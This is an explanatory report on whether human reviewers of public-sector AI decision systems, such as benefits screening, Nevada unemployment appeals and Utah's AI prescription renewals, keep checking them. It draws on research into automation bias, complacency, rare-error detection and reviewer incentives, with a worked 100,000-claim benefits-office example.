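# Can a public AI decision system be trusted once people have stopped questioning it?

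## The system, its reviewers and the people it decides about

A decision system is software that recommends or makes decisions about members of the public. Some apply fixed rules, some calculate a statistical score, and newer ones use a language model, an AI that reads and writes text. The organisation that runs the system usually appoints a person, called a reviewer, to check the system's output before or after it takes effect.

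According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing an AI model that picks out claims for Universal Credit, a state benefit, for closer review, and has promised that staff will make all the decisions. Blake, in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, lists Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia among the American states that have paid for AI to review food-assistance cases and flag possible problems. South Africa relied on automated vetting to establish who qualified for a relief grant it launched in 2020. The country's High Court found the vetting unconstitutional, and the government's appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

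Suppose one of these systems has been running for years, its reviewers almost always agree with it, and few people complain. Does that record show that the system deserves trust?

Police in Spain use VioGén, an algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, and outside auditors found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, cites the audit in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It cautions that so much agreement may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about how much independent judgment the officers still exercise. The percentage alone can't resolve those doubts, because if VioGén is nearly always right, officers who think hard about every case will nearly always agree with it, and so will officers who think about none of them.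 The two groups differ in what they do when a recommendation is wrong, so it helps to follow one such case.

### Where someone could catch a mistake

Nevada's unemployment appeals are a useful example because officials have described most of the steps. Someone who disputes an unemployment benefit decision gets a hearing before a referee, who is a state employee. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the hearing takes place over Zoom, and an AI tool from Google compares the transcript with earlier cases and with state and federal law, then recommends a decision for the referee to verify. In March 2026, the state was about to start using the tool. Officials expected it to produce a ruling in five minutes and the human review to take another 10 to 30, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers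 are skeptical* (2026).

Other decision systems have much the same chain, give or take a link, and at each link somebody could catch a mistake:

1. The office gathers data, such as an application form, a payroll record or a transcript. A claimant who can see her own file could spot a wrong figure here, and so could the clerk who enters it.
2. The system turns the data into a recommendation. Testers can find faults before launch by running old cases through it. Nevada's testers did this and found that the tool sometimes referred to the wrong state law and did not gather information from all the documents in an appeal. The agency's director told The Nevada Independent that both problems were fixed.
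3. The reviewer compares the recommendation with the file and accepts or rejects it. Where review comes before the decision, this is the last chance to stop a mistake before it reaches anyone.
4. The office makes the decision and informs the person concerned, who may recognise a mistake if the letter gives reasons.
5. That person complains or appeals, and a referee, a tribunal or a court looks at the case again.
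6. The office corrects the case. It can also search for other cases with the same fault and have the developers repair the system, which is what helps the people who never appealed.

Several of these chances are weaker than they seem. The EDPS warns against counting on the second link, where designers often assume that a system will hand an unusual case to a person. Many systems are poor at recognising the limits of their competence, and even one that registers high uncertainty will carry on unless somebody has built a way for it to hand the case over. In policing, the third link can come too late. Where a system picks people out for arrest and search, the police may already have stopped someone by the time an officer assesses the match and lets the person go.

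The fifth link works for only some mistakes. Claimants have a reason to appeal when the office wrongly refuses them, but very little when it wrongly pays them. Both kinds of mistake are common in benefits work even without AI. In SNAP, the American food-assistance programme, the official payment error rate, which combines overpayments and underpayments, was 10.62% in the 2025 fiscal year, as Blake notes. An office that learned about its mistakes only from appeals would hear mostly about the underpayments.

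Nevada chose the fifth link for its tool: the appeal, where a claimant hopes somebody will take a fresh look at what went wrong the first time. A referee who signed the draft without checking it would remove one of the main chances to catch errors from every earlier link, including those people made without any software.

### How much of the deciding a person does

Organisations place the reviewer in this chain in different ways. Sometimes the system gives advice and nothing happens until a person confirms it. Sometimes its decisions take effect automatically, but a person monitors them and can step in or reverse them. Other systems decide alone, and nobody looks at a case unless the claimant complains.

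One scheme in Utah covers roughly the whole range of human review. The state temporarily relaxes its licensing rules for some companies so that it can test AI in practice. One of them, Legion, uses an AI to renew psychiatric prescriptions, such as antidepressants, for patients who already take them. The Utah Department of Commerce requires a physician to review each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, and the physician and the AI must agree more than 98% of the time. Physicians review the next 1,000 requests after the prescription has gone to the pharmacy, and agreement must be above 99%. From then on, they check a random sample each month. The AI must still pass a patient to a clinician if it detects, for example, suicidality or pregnancy, or if the patient asks. But if a patient isn't passed to a clinician and the renewal isn't in the sample, in effect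 no person is involved in the decision at this last stage.

The EDPS points out that this kind of sampling finds harm only after it has happened, and that a system may keep performing badly for a small group if the sample includes few people from that group. It recommends sampling across different groups and checking more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

In an earlier Utah pilot, the company Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines, and there is already a dispute about how much the reviewers' agreement with it shows. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot. Officials declined. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) relies on the fact that a physician still reviewed every renewal, and it invites the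 board to judge the AI by how often physicians agree with it and how often it passes cases to them. This is reasonable as long as the physicians are really checking. But they review a renewal that the AI has already proposed, and a physician who had slipped into approving everything would raise the agreement rate, making the pilot look ready for its next phase, which has less review.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers were still questioning the system in its early months. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, about three months in, clinicians had disagreed with the system in a number of cases, which the company analysed and rated as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst, and nobody had reported a serious safety incident. These disagreements show that reviewers were reading at least some of the files. In October, Bruce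 (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the state had since approved an AI that writes first prescriptions for acne, again with three stages of physician review.

An organisation may also call a system advisory when, in practice, it makes the decisions. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, an algorithm that sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. The EDPS gives this as an example of "quasi-automation", in which a person formally decides but accepts the output largely because a machine produced it. The EDPS suggests that organisations whose staff rely this heavily on a system should supervise it as if it were operating on its own.

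### Words for the ways that checking fails

The Durham officers may have shown automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of seeking and weighing the evidence oneself. A caseworker shows it when she sees "refuse" on the screen and signs without opening the payslips. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated advice in hiring, quotes the usual formal definition from Mosier and colleagues, in which people use the machine's cue as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

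The same definition separates two kinds of error. A commission error means acting on wrong automated advice, such as when a doctor withholds a safe drug because the prescribing software raises a false alarm. An omission error means missing a problem because the system did not flag it, such as when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact dangerously and the software gives no warning. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with such software, found both kinds.

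Whether commission or omission errors are the bigger concern depends largely on what the system does. A tool that recommends an answer for every claim, like Nevada's, gives its reviewer constant chances to make commission errors. The British and American benefits tools pick out some claims for attention. With these tools, omission errors may be harder to find, because staff have less reason to open a claim the system passed over.

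Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that is usually right. A physician who read the first fifty renewals line by line and now skims them has become complacent, even if she has not yet missed anything. Skip Daly, a Nevada state senator who opposes the appeals tool, described this worry to The Nevada Independent: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." Complacency overlaps with automation bias, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, sets out to explain the two together. The review finds that complacency arises when other tasks compete for the person's attention, as they do in most offices.

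In ordinary speech, "trust" covers several things that this report separates. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose by it. Reliance is the act of following the system. Trustworthiness is whether the system deserves to be followed. A caseworker who believes the software reads payslips well trusts it. Her colleague thinks it reads them poorly but accepts its answers because forty files are due by five o'clock, so he relies on it without trusting it. The software is trustworthy on payslips if it reads them correctly, whatever either caseworker thinks.

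Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds what the system can do and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies of people working with AI advice, uses similar terms for behaviour. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Under the definition it adopts, reliance is appropriate when a person can tell correct advice from incorrect and acts on the difference. Someone who accepts every answer from a very accurate system will get good results but won't meet this standard, because she is complying without judging whether each answer is correct.

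A long run of agreement shows only that reviewers relied on the system. They may have agreed because they trusted it or because they were busy, and neither reason makes it trustworthy.

Symbolic oversight is human review that formally exists but almost never changes a wrong outcome. When England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, it set up an external advisory group that had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied. A reviewer who approves a thousand correct recommendations in a row is still providing real oversight if she would have stopped an incorrect one.

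### A benefits office with 100,000 claims

Suppose a benefits office receives 100,000 claims a year. An AI reads the form and supporting documents for each claim and recommends "grant" or "refuse". A caseworker sees the recommendation together with the file and either confirms it or decides the other way. The claimant then gets a letter, and anyone refused can appeal.

The example assumes that every claim has one right answer under the rules, which real offices can't always count on. Nevada's contract with Google required a 90% success rate, where "success" meant that state workers judged the tool's decision correct, so the measure is only as reliable as their judgement.

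The error rate, q, is the share of the AI's recommendations that are wrong, counting both wrong grants and wrong refusals. The detection rate, d, is the share of those wrong recommendations that caseworkers catch. The false override rate, f, is the share of correct recommendations that caseworkers wrongly reject. The detection rate means little without the false override rate, because a caseworker who rejected every recommendation would catch every error but do a great deal of damage by rejecting the correct ones too.

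The override rate is the share of all recommendations that the caseworkers reject. It equals qd + (1 − q)f, where qd is the share that were wrong and rejected, and (1 − q)f is the share that were correct but rejected. The office can calculate this rate from its computer log, which records every click on "confirm" or "reject". The log doesn't show which recommendations were wrong, so the office can't use it alone to calculate q, d or f.

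## Why people accept a machine's wrong answer

In one claim at that benefits office, a woman has applied for support, and one of her payslips includes a one-off bonus. The AI counts the bonus as regular monthly pay, which puts her over the income limit, so it recommends "refuse". Her caseworker has the payslip in the file, but he sees "refuse" on the screen and confirms the refusal. Without the recommendation, he would probably have spotted the bonus and granted the claim.

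The caseworker may never have looked at the payslip, because the recommendation seemed to have dealt with it already. Or he may have read it with the recommendation to refuse in mind, seen a total above the limit and not asked what made it up. Psychologists have found support for both explanations. They began by studying aviation, where people supervised automatic equipment long before caseworkers did.

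### From cockpits to clinics

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports one of the founding experiments. Participants monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Some had only the instruments, while others also had a computer that tracked the instruments and recommended what to do. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. Participants without the computer did better at monitoring. Those who had it made omission errors, missing events when it failed to prompt them, and commission errors, following its recommendations even when these contradicted their training and other, fully accurate instruments.

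Everyone in that experiment had the information needed to get the answer right. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey link complacency to competing tasks and explain automation bias in much the same way, as people taking their attention away from a task that a machine appears to be handling. The instruments (or the payslips) stay on display, but people look at them less often or take in less when they do. The review found this in experts as well as beginners.

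Goddard and colleagues, who reviewed the medical experiments in 2012, proposed counting clinicians as misled by software only if they gave the right answer alone and then switched to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice. This excludes those who would have made the mistake anyway. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), the studies in that review put the rate of such switches at between 6% and 11%. The paper also cites a pooled estimate that wrong advice from medical software raises the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%. The harm is real, but neither figure suggests that clinicians simply follow the software's advice.

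### How a wrong estimate pulls a right one

Rosbach and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 28 people who work with tissue samples, 25 of them pathologists and most with more than 15 years' experience. Participants estimated by eye what percentage of the cells in each of 20 images were tumour cells. They first did this alone, then judged the same images at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they judged half the images against a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working image-recognition program, accurate on about half the images and badly off on many of the others.

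With the AI's help, the experts' mean error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. To look for automation bias, the researchers checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that a sample needs for one kind of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert switched to the AI's side of that threshold. The switch corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a right answer with a wrong one 38 times, so the automation bias rate was about 7% (38 of 560).

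That 7% is hard to translate into a detection rate. The 560 estimates include those where the AI was right, so the experts must have followed more than 7% of the wrong advice. But nobody did the second round without the AI, and estimates by eye vary a good deal from one day to the next, so some of the 38 reversals might have happened anyway.

The study also measured anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. Someone who shows automation bias may adopt the machine's answer outright. An anchored person still forms her own judgement, but the machine's answer pulls it. The researchers estimated the pull by treating each final answer as a weighted mix of the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's:

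final estimate ≈ 0.55 × own estimate + 0.44 × AI estimate + a constant

If a pathologist's own estimate is 20% and the AI's is 40%, the formula without its constant puts her final answer at about 29%. Although she rejected the AI's figure as much too high, her answer is now also above the 25% line.

Rosbach and colleagues point out that moving one's estimate about halfway towards advice is generally reasonable when the advice is well meant and independent of that estimate, and that people usually move only about 30% of the way. But a hospital should worry that people still moved towards the AI's estimates when those were poor, although they moved less.

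Time pressure had a more limited effect than the researchers expected. The experts switched from a right answer to a wrong one 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. When they did switch, their final answers were further from the truth under the countdown, by an average of 27.8 points compared with 19.4. The AI's weight in the formula also rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Time pressure seems to have made the experts rely more on the AI without making them give up right answers more often, though 19 cases in each condition is weak evidence. Earlier studies also disagree on whether time pressure increases or reduces reliance on automation. Most time pressure in a hospital or benefits office comes from a long queue of cases, which a countdown on each image imitates poorly.

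Experts with more experience relied less on the AI, but those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more. A reviewer's confidence in a decision made with the system's help is therefore weak evidence that he checked it.

Because a caseworker can only choose "grant" or "refuse", the recommendation's influence would show up in how much contrary evidence he needs before he departs from it. If he had started with no answer, one odd line on a payslip might have been enough to persuade him.

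### Advice that fits a stereotype

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that are closer to decisions about members of the public than the studies of flight simulators and tissue samples. In the first, participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more often than the expert, which suggests that they were not deferring to the machine simply because it was a machine.

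The second experiment repeated that result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The researchers use the term "selective adherence" for this tendency to follow advice more readily when it agrees with a stereotype. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference.

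In the third experiment, the researchers tested civil servants and again found no sign of automation bias. This time they found no selective adherence either. They ran the experiment shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and used a discriminatory algorithm. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show how the same officials would have behaved a few years earlier or would behave a few years later.

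These results need not contradict the flight experiment, because the two studies compared different things. Skitka and her colleagues compared people who had a computer's advice with people who had none, while Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared a computer's advice with a person's. A machine's advice could draw people away from the evidence, but no more than an expert's does. In that case, a benefits office would have the same problem if a senior colleague wrote "refuse" on every file, although no colleague could do that for 100,000 claims a year.

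Selective adherence also matters when an office measures how well its reviewers catch errors. Suppose caseworkers catch 60% of the AI's wrong refusals overall, but 70% for most claimants and 30% for a minority whom they half expect to be ineligible. The overall rate would not show this difference, and the office could truthfully report that its staff often overrule the system.

### When people turn down good advice

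People sometimes rely on machines too little, as Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed in *Algorithm aversion* (2015). After watching an algorithm get some forecasts wrong, people became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. They seemed to forgive the human's mistakes more easily. Other experiments have found the reverse, "algorithm appreciation", in which people give more weight to advice when they think it comes from an algorithm.

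*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) treats algorithm aversion and automation bias as opposing tendencies, and says that the type of task and the level of automation indicate which is likely to be stronger. The study examines a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where staff use a statistical risk score to help decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault caused the software to show some wrong scores. Staff had not been told about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. They had other information about each family and evidently used it.

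Automation bias and algorithm aversion seem to be separate tendencies, so an office may not be able to correct too much deference by adding a little suspicion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the United States Military Academy with the general public and finds the military group less susceptible to automation bias. It also concludes that reducing automation bias does not automatically reduce algorithm aversion, and that the two may need separate remedies. In the benefits office, caseworkers could therefore get better at catching wrong recommendations (a higher d) and still reject just as many correct ones (the same f).

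### What people learn from using an assistant repeatedly

Most of these experiments measure isolated decisions, whereas reviewers see the same system every day and might learn how good it is. Whether they do is more pressing with language models, which can give reasons for a wrong answer as fluently as for a right one.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this. In the first three, psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor and answered them again. The advisor was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, and the researchers had told it which answer to argue for.

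In the first four conversations, the assistant built a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many participants switched to its answer. Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation in Experiment 1 but not in Experiment 2. Because those two experiments were run at different times, the researchers randomly assigned people in Experiment 3 to get feedback or not. The table shows how often people switched to the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation.

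| Assistant's record so far | Experiment 1, feedback | Experiment 2, no feedback | Experiment 3, feedback | Experiment 3, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% | not tested | not tested |
| Never right | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

The figures for Experiment 3 are lower because it was harder to talk people out of their answer to the last question. In the first two experiments, the last question was one the participant felt unsure about. In Experiment 3, it was the one she had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer.

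When people received feedback, they relied much more on an assistant that had been right. Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. In Experiment 3, the figure was 48% for the never-right assistant and 38% for the always-right one, but a gap of that size could easily be chance.

The participants could spot errors, and they rejected many of the false answers. During the first four conversations of Experiment 2, when the assistant disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% of the time if it was never right. Yet in the fifth conversation they were no warier of the assistant that had given them false answers.

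People may accept a machine's wrong answer partly because they can't tell from a disagreement alone who is mistaken. Participants who rejected the assistant's answer had good reason to doubt themselves, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence across the experiments were wrong. A caseworker who disagrees with the AI about a claim is in much the same position until somebody establishes the right answer.

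People relied heavily on the assistant from the start, although the researchers had expected them to begin cautiously and rely on it more as it proved accurate. Experiment 4 showed this most clearly. It compared GPT-5, a newer model, with human advisors who had the same instructions to persuade. The participants were adults recruited online, and all of them received feedback. In the first conversation, before either kind of advisor had a record, people who disagreed with the model adopted its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for the human advisors. After the model had given four correct answers, its rate was 90%, which was not a significant increase.

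The experiments can't fully separate the causes of this high early acceptance, but much of the effect seems to come from the arguments. In Experiment 3, some participants saw only a one-line message stating the supposedly correct answer, and 17% of them switched to it, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisors' and contained far more mathematics. The participants also earned nothing extra for being right, so they had little reason to keep their own answers.

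Because people start out accepting most of a machine's answers, its errors affect later acceptance more than its successes do. If people already accept four answers in five, acceptance can fall much further than it can rise. In Experiment 1, the never-right assistant's success rate fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth, and the half-right assistant's fell from 77% to 54%. The always-right assistant's rate rose from 80% to 95%, so a good record can still increase acceptance.

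Evidence of error did not stop many participants from following the assistant. At the end of Experiment 1, participants rated how likely they would be to follow the never-right assistant's advice in real life at an average of 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them had followed it in the conversation they had just finished. This fits Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance well, since participants didn't trust the assistant but still relied on it when they were unsure of their own answer.

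These results may not fully carry over to a public office. GPT-4.5 was instructed to argue for whichever answer the researchers chose, and a benefits system has no such instruction. A screen that shows only "refuse" is more like the study's one-line messages. With feedback, people followed those messages 25% of the time after a good record and 6% after a bad one. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. The pattern was similar to that in the conversations, but the messages influenced people much less. A tool that writes a whole ruling for a referee to sign, like Nevada's, is probably closer to the conversations. The study also used only five short chats in one sitting, so it can't show what happens after a year.

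### Feedback that changes nothing

Telling reviewers how the system has performed may not be enough. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used an AI for grammar questions, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 trials, participants found out whether the AI had been right and then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases, the rating did not change.

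Leaving a rating unchanged is sometimes harmless. A person who expects the AI to be right, and then sees that it is, has little reason to revise their rating, and participants did change their ratings more often when the result was more surprising. Some may also have changed their minds slightly without bothering to move the slider. But the participants who never changed their ratings had seen results just as surprising as everyone else's. By the end of a task, their ratings were about 30 points away from the AI's real accuracy, compared with 21 points for the others.

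Biswas and colleagues compared the changes in people's ratings with a Bayesian benchmark, the change that probability theory prescribes given a person's starting belief. Across all ratings, people moved about half as far as the benchmark. Among only the ratings that changed, they moved about 95% as far, although excluding unchanged ratings is bound to raise the figure. This suggests that an office that gives its reviewers accuracy figures may need to worry more about reviewers not reacting to them than about reviewers overreacting.

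### Checking without finding the fault

People who do keep checking may check the wrong thing. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed regular users of AI, one of whom said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." They then gave 36 people with some knowledge of the programming language Python two rounds of three small tasks to complete with a coding agent, an AI that writes and edits code by itself. In each round, the agent produced one correct program, one with a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and one with a defect that the checks missed. The instructions warned everyone that passing the checks did not guarantee a correct program.

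In the first round, participants fixed the silent defect in 28% of cases. They then saw how their programs had performed, and in the second round they fixed it in 51% of cases. Participants who missed a silent defect were usually unaware of it, and in 79% of the misses they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants did some checking beyond the compulsory minimum in 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks, so laziness explains little of this. But often they just reran the example that came with the task, or asked the agent to check its own work. They tested something that the requirements gave them reason to worry about in only 40 tasks, and in 35 of these the test produced evidence of the defect. Five times, a participant had that evidence on the screen and misread it.

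In one task, a program that added up a member's charges silently ignored refunds. Testing it with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the balance should have been zero. A cancelled charge would have been a reasonable test too, but it would not have revealed the defect. The caseworker with the bonus payslip could fail in the same way. He might confirm that the name and total on the payslip match the form and feel that he has checked the claim.

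Seeing a failure seemed to make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. When a silent defect came straight after a program that had visibly failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct program came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive, since those 11 cases come from only six people. If the effect is real, people who review an accurate system may seldom be alert when an error comes, because with an error rate of 2% they see on average 49 correct recommendations for every wrong one.

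### The fewer the errors, the easier they are to miss

Research on visual search gives a separate reason to expect trouble with accurate systems. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a simple version of screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

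Professionals also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped a set of breast X-rays into the normal workload of a screening clinic, where cancer is rare, and had specialists read the same X-rays in a separate session where half the cases had cancer. The specialists missed about 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the separate session.

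People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a find. This is reasonable to some extent, because if real faults are very rare, most things that look like faults will turn out not to be. A similar calculation, covered in the next section, can make it reasonable for a busy reviewer to check less. But the effect also means that the detection rate, d, may fall as the error rate, q, falls, so d can't be treated as a fixed quality of the reviewer.

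As a hypothetical example, suppose the benefits office's AI is wrong on 10% of its 100,000 claims and caseworkers miss 15% of the errors, so 1,500 of the 10,000 wrong recommendations get through. The developers then improve the system until it is wrong on only 1% of claims. If caseworkers still miss 15% of the errors, 150 get through. If they have become less careful and miss 30%, 300 get through. In the second case, claimants as a whole are still much better off, but anyone whose claim the AI gets wrong is twice as likely as before to have the mistake confirmed.

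Those miss rates for X-rays can't be assumed to hold for benefit claims, because a caseworker can work through a fixed list of documents rather than scan a picture for something that may not be there. An office would have to measure whether d falls in file review and, if so, how steeply.

### Judges who went back to their old habits

Seeing a system's recommendations day after day is not always enough to make people defer to it. In 2011 Kentucky began to require judges to consider a risk score, calculated from a fixed list of factors, when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. The law made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate scores, but judges could depart from it. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that judges' decisions changed considerably when the law took effect, but that much of the change wore off over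 the following years as they returned to their earlier habits.

The judges differed from the students in Jones's experiments in ways that may explain this. They had been setting bail for years before the score came into use, so they could compare it with their own experienced judgment. They also had to answer for the result. Kentucky elects its judges, and a defendant who commits a serious crime after release can end up in the news, while a person jailed unnecessarily seldom does. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* notes that people show less automation bias when they have to account for their decisions, and cites elected judges as a case where this might matter. Stevenson's figures are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it.

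They also do not show that the judges were checking the scores well. A judge who goes back to old habits may ignore good recommendations along with bad ones, and a high override rate would then come largely from false overrides. Judges' independence from a system helps the public only if they reject mainly its bad recommendations.

The effect of long use on a reviewer seems to depend heavily on whether he has his own answer and whether he learns which answer was right. If the caseworker who confirmed the refusal joined the office after the AI was introduced, he has never decided a claim without it. He will also hear about the bonus only if the woman appeals. A colleague who spent ten years reading payslips before the system arrived is more likely to question the bonus, at least as long as she keeps the skill, but she may also overrule the AI when it is right.

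## Why checking stops being worth the effort

The recommendation on his screen may have swayed the caseworker who confirmed the refusal over a one-off bonus. But a caseworker without that bias, who knows exactly how often the AI is wrong, could also decide not to open the payslips, because checking takes time and most checks find nothing.

Suppose a proper check takes five minutes and catches 80% of the AI's errors, so d = 0.8. (Here d describes a caseworker who makes the check. One who skips it catches nothing.) The chance that any one check catches an error is q × d, the error rate times the detection rate. A caseworker who weighs only his own costs and benefits will check a claim when

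q × d × his stake > the cost of the check

His stake is what he personally loses if an error gets through, measured in the same units as the cost.

When the AI is wrong on 10% of claims, each check has an 8% chance of catching an error, so he finds one for every 12.5 claims he checks, which takes about an hour. If the developers get the error rate down to 0.5%, he is still just as good at reading payslips, but he finds one error for every 250 claims, which takes about 21 hours.

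The woman with the bonus might well think months of support are worth 21 hours of a caseworker's time. The caseworker has far less to lose. If she appeals, he may have some extra work and an awkward talk with his manager, and if she doesn't, he may never find out about the mistake. Many caseworkers care about claimants, which gives them more reason to check, but few would feel her lost income as keenly as she does.

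Suppose the caseworker would give up two hours of his own time to prevent one wrong decision. Under the rule, he checks when the error rate is above about 5.2%, which is 5 minutes divided by 0.8 × 120 minutes. If every caseworker in the office is like him, an improvement in the AI can hurt claimants. At a 6% error rate, the caseworkers check everything and 1,200 of the 6,000 errors get through. At 5%, they stop checking and all 5,000 get through. The AI's error rate would have to fall to 1.2% before claimants were as well off as they had been at 6%. Real caseworkers differ, so they wouldn't all stop checking at the same point, but the office could still let more errors through as its software improved.

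Checking also does some harm. Suppose caseworkers wrongly reject 1% of the correct recommendations they check. If the AI's error rate is 10%, they catch about nine errors for every correct recommendation they overturn. If it is 0.5%, they overturn about 2.5 correct recommendations for every error they catch. Then even a caseworker who put the claimants' interests first might do better to accept the AI's answer, unless the errors he catches are much more serious than the ones he makes.

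### Similar skills, opposite habits

Under this rule, two caseworkers with nearly the same skills can also behave in opposite ways. With an error rate of 5% and a stake of two hours, a check is worth 4.8 minutes of a caseworker's time. Someone who can do it in four and a half minutes checks every claim, while a colleague who needs five minutes checks none.

In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) find abrupt switches of this kind in a fuller model. A worker in the model can do a task by hand or give it to an AI, and can then either check the AI's result or leave it unchecked. The worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of work given to the AI, so the best choice is nearly always to hand over all of it or none. A tiny difference in ability can therefore switch a worker between these options.

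Their model also includes the effort of redoing the task when a worker finds an error, which the simple rule leaves out. If the caseworker opens the payslips, a claim he could have closed in seconds may take half an hour, so he has even less reason to check.

Having an AI available can't make the worker in this model worse off, because he is free to ignore it. It can make the institution worse off, because the institution bears losses that he doesn't. In Huang and colleagues' numerical example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution. The worker may therefore gain by handing over a task that the institution would rather he did himself. Workers who are good at spotting the AI's errors tend to become more valuable to the institution, while those who are bad at it may become less valuable. With some workers, a better AI leaves the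 institution worse off, because they hand over too much to it. The workers in all these cases are fully rational and judge the AI correctly.

### Paying reviewers to be right

An office could pay the caseworker for accuracy to give him a greater stake in being right. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, two professors at the Wharton business school, argue that this gets harder as the AI gets better, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as errors become rarer, because people must spend effort checking output that is almost always correct.

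In the benefits office, the bonus needed to make checking worthwhile can rise steeply as the AI's errors become rarer. Suppose a caseworker values his time at £20 an hour, so a five-minute check costs him about £1.67, and the office pays him a bonus for every claim he decides correctly. Checking raises his chance of earning the bonus by only q × d, the chance that the AI is wrong and he catches the error. At an error rate of 10%, the bonus has to be about £21 a claim to make the check worthwhile, and at 0.5% it has to be about £417. Nearly all of that £417 rewards him for claims that the AI got right and that he could have approved without looking. Over 100,000 claims, the office's bill rises from about £2 million to nearly £42 million, for only about £167,000 worth of checking time.

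Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that no bonus based only on accuracy completely avoids the problem. If the AI is wrong in a share q of cases, a reviewer who accepts everything is right in a share 1 − q. A reviewer who checks, and catches a share d of the errors, is right in a share 1 − q(1 − d). As the AI improves and q approaches zero, both shares approach 100%, so accuracy becomes a weaker basis for paying the two reviewers differently. The expected payment needed to motivate checking therefore grows without limit. It must grow at least in proportion to 1/q if pay rises linearly with the number of correct answers. Under any other rule based on accuracy, it must grow at least in proportion to log(1/q) for a reviewer who values each extra pound equally.

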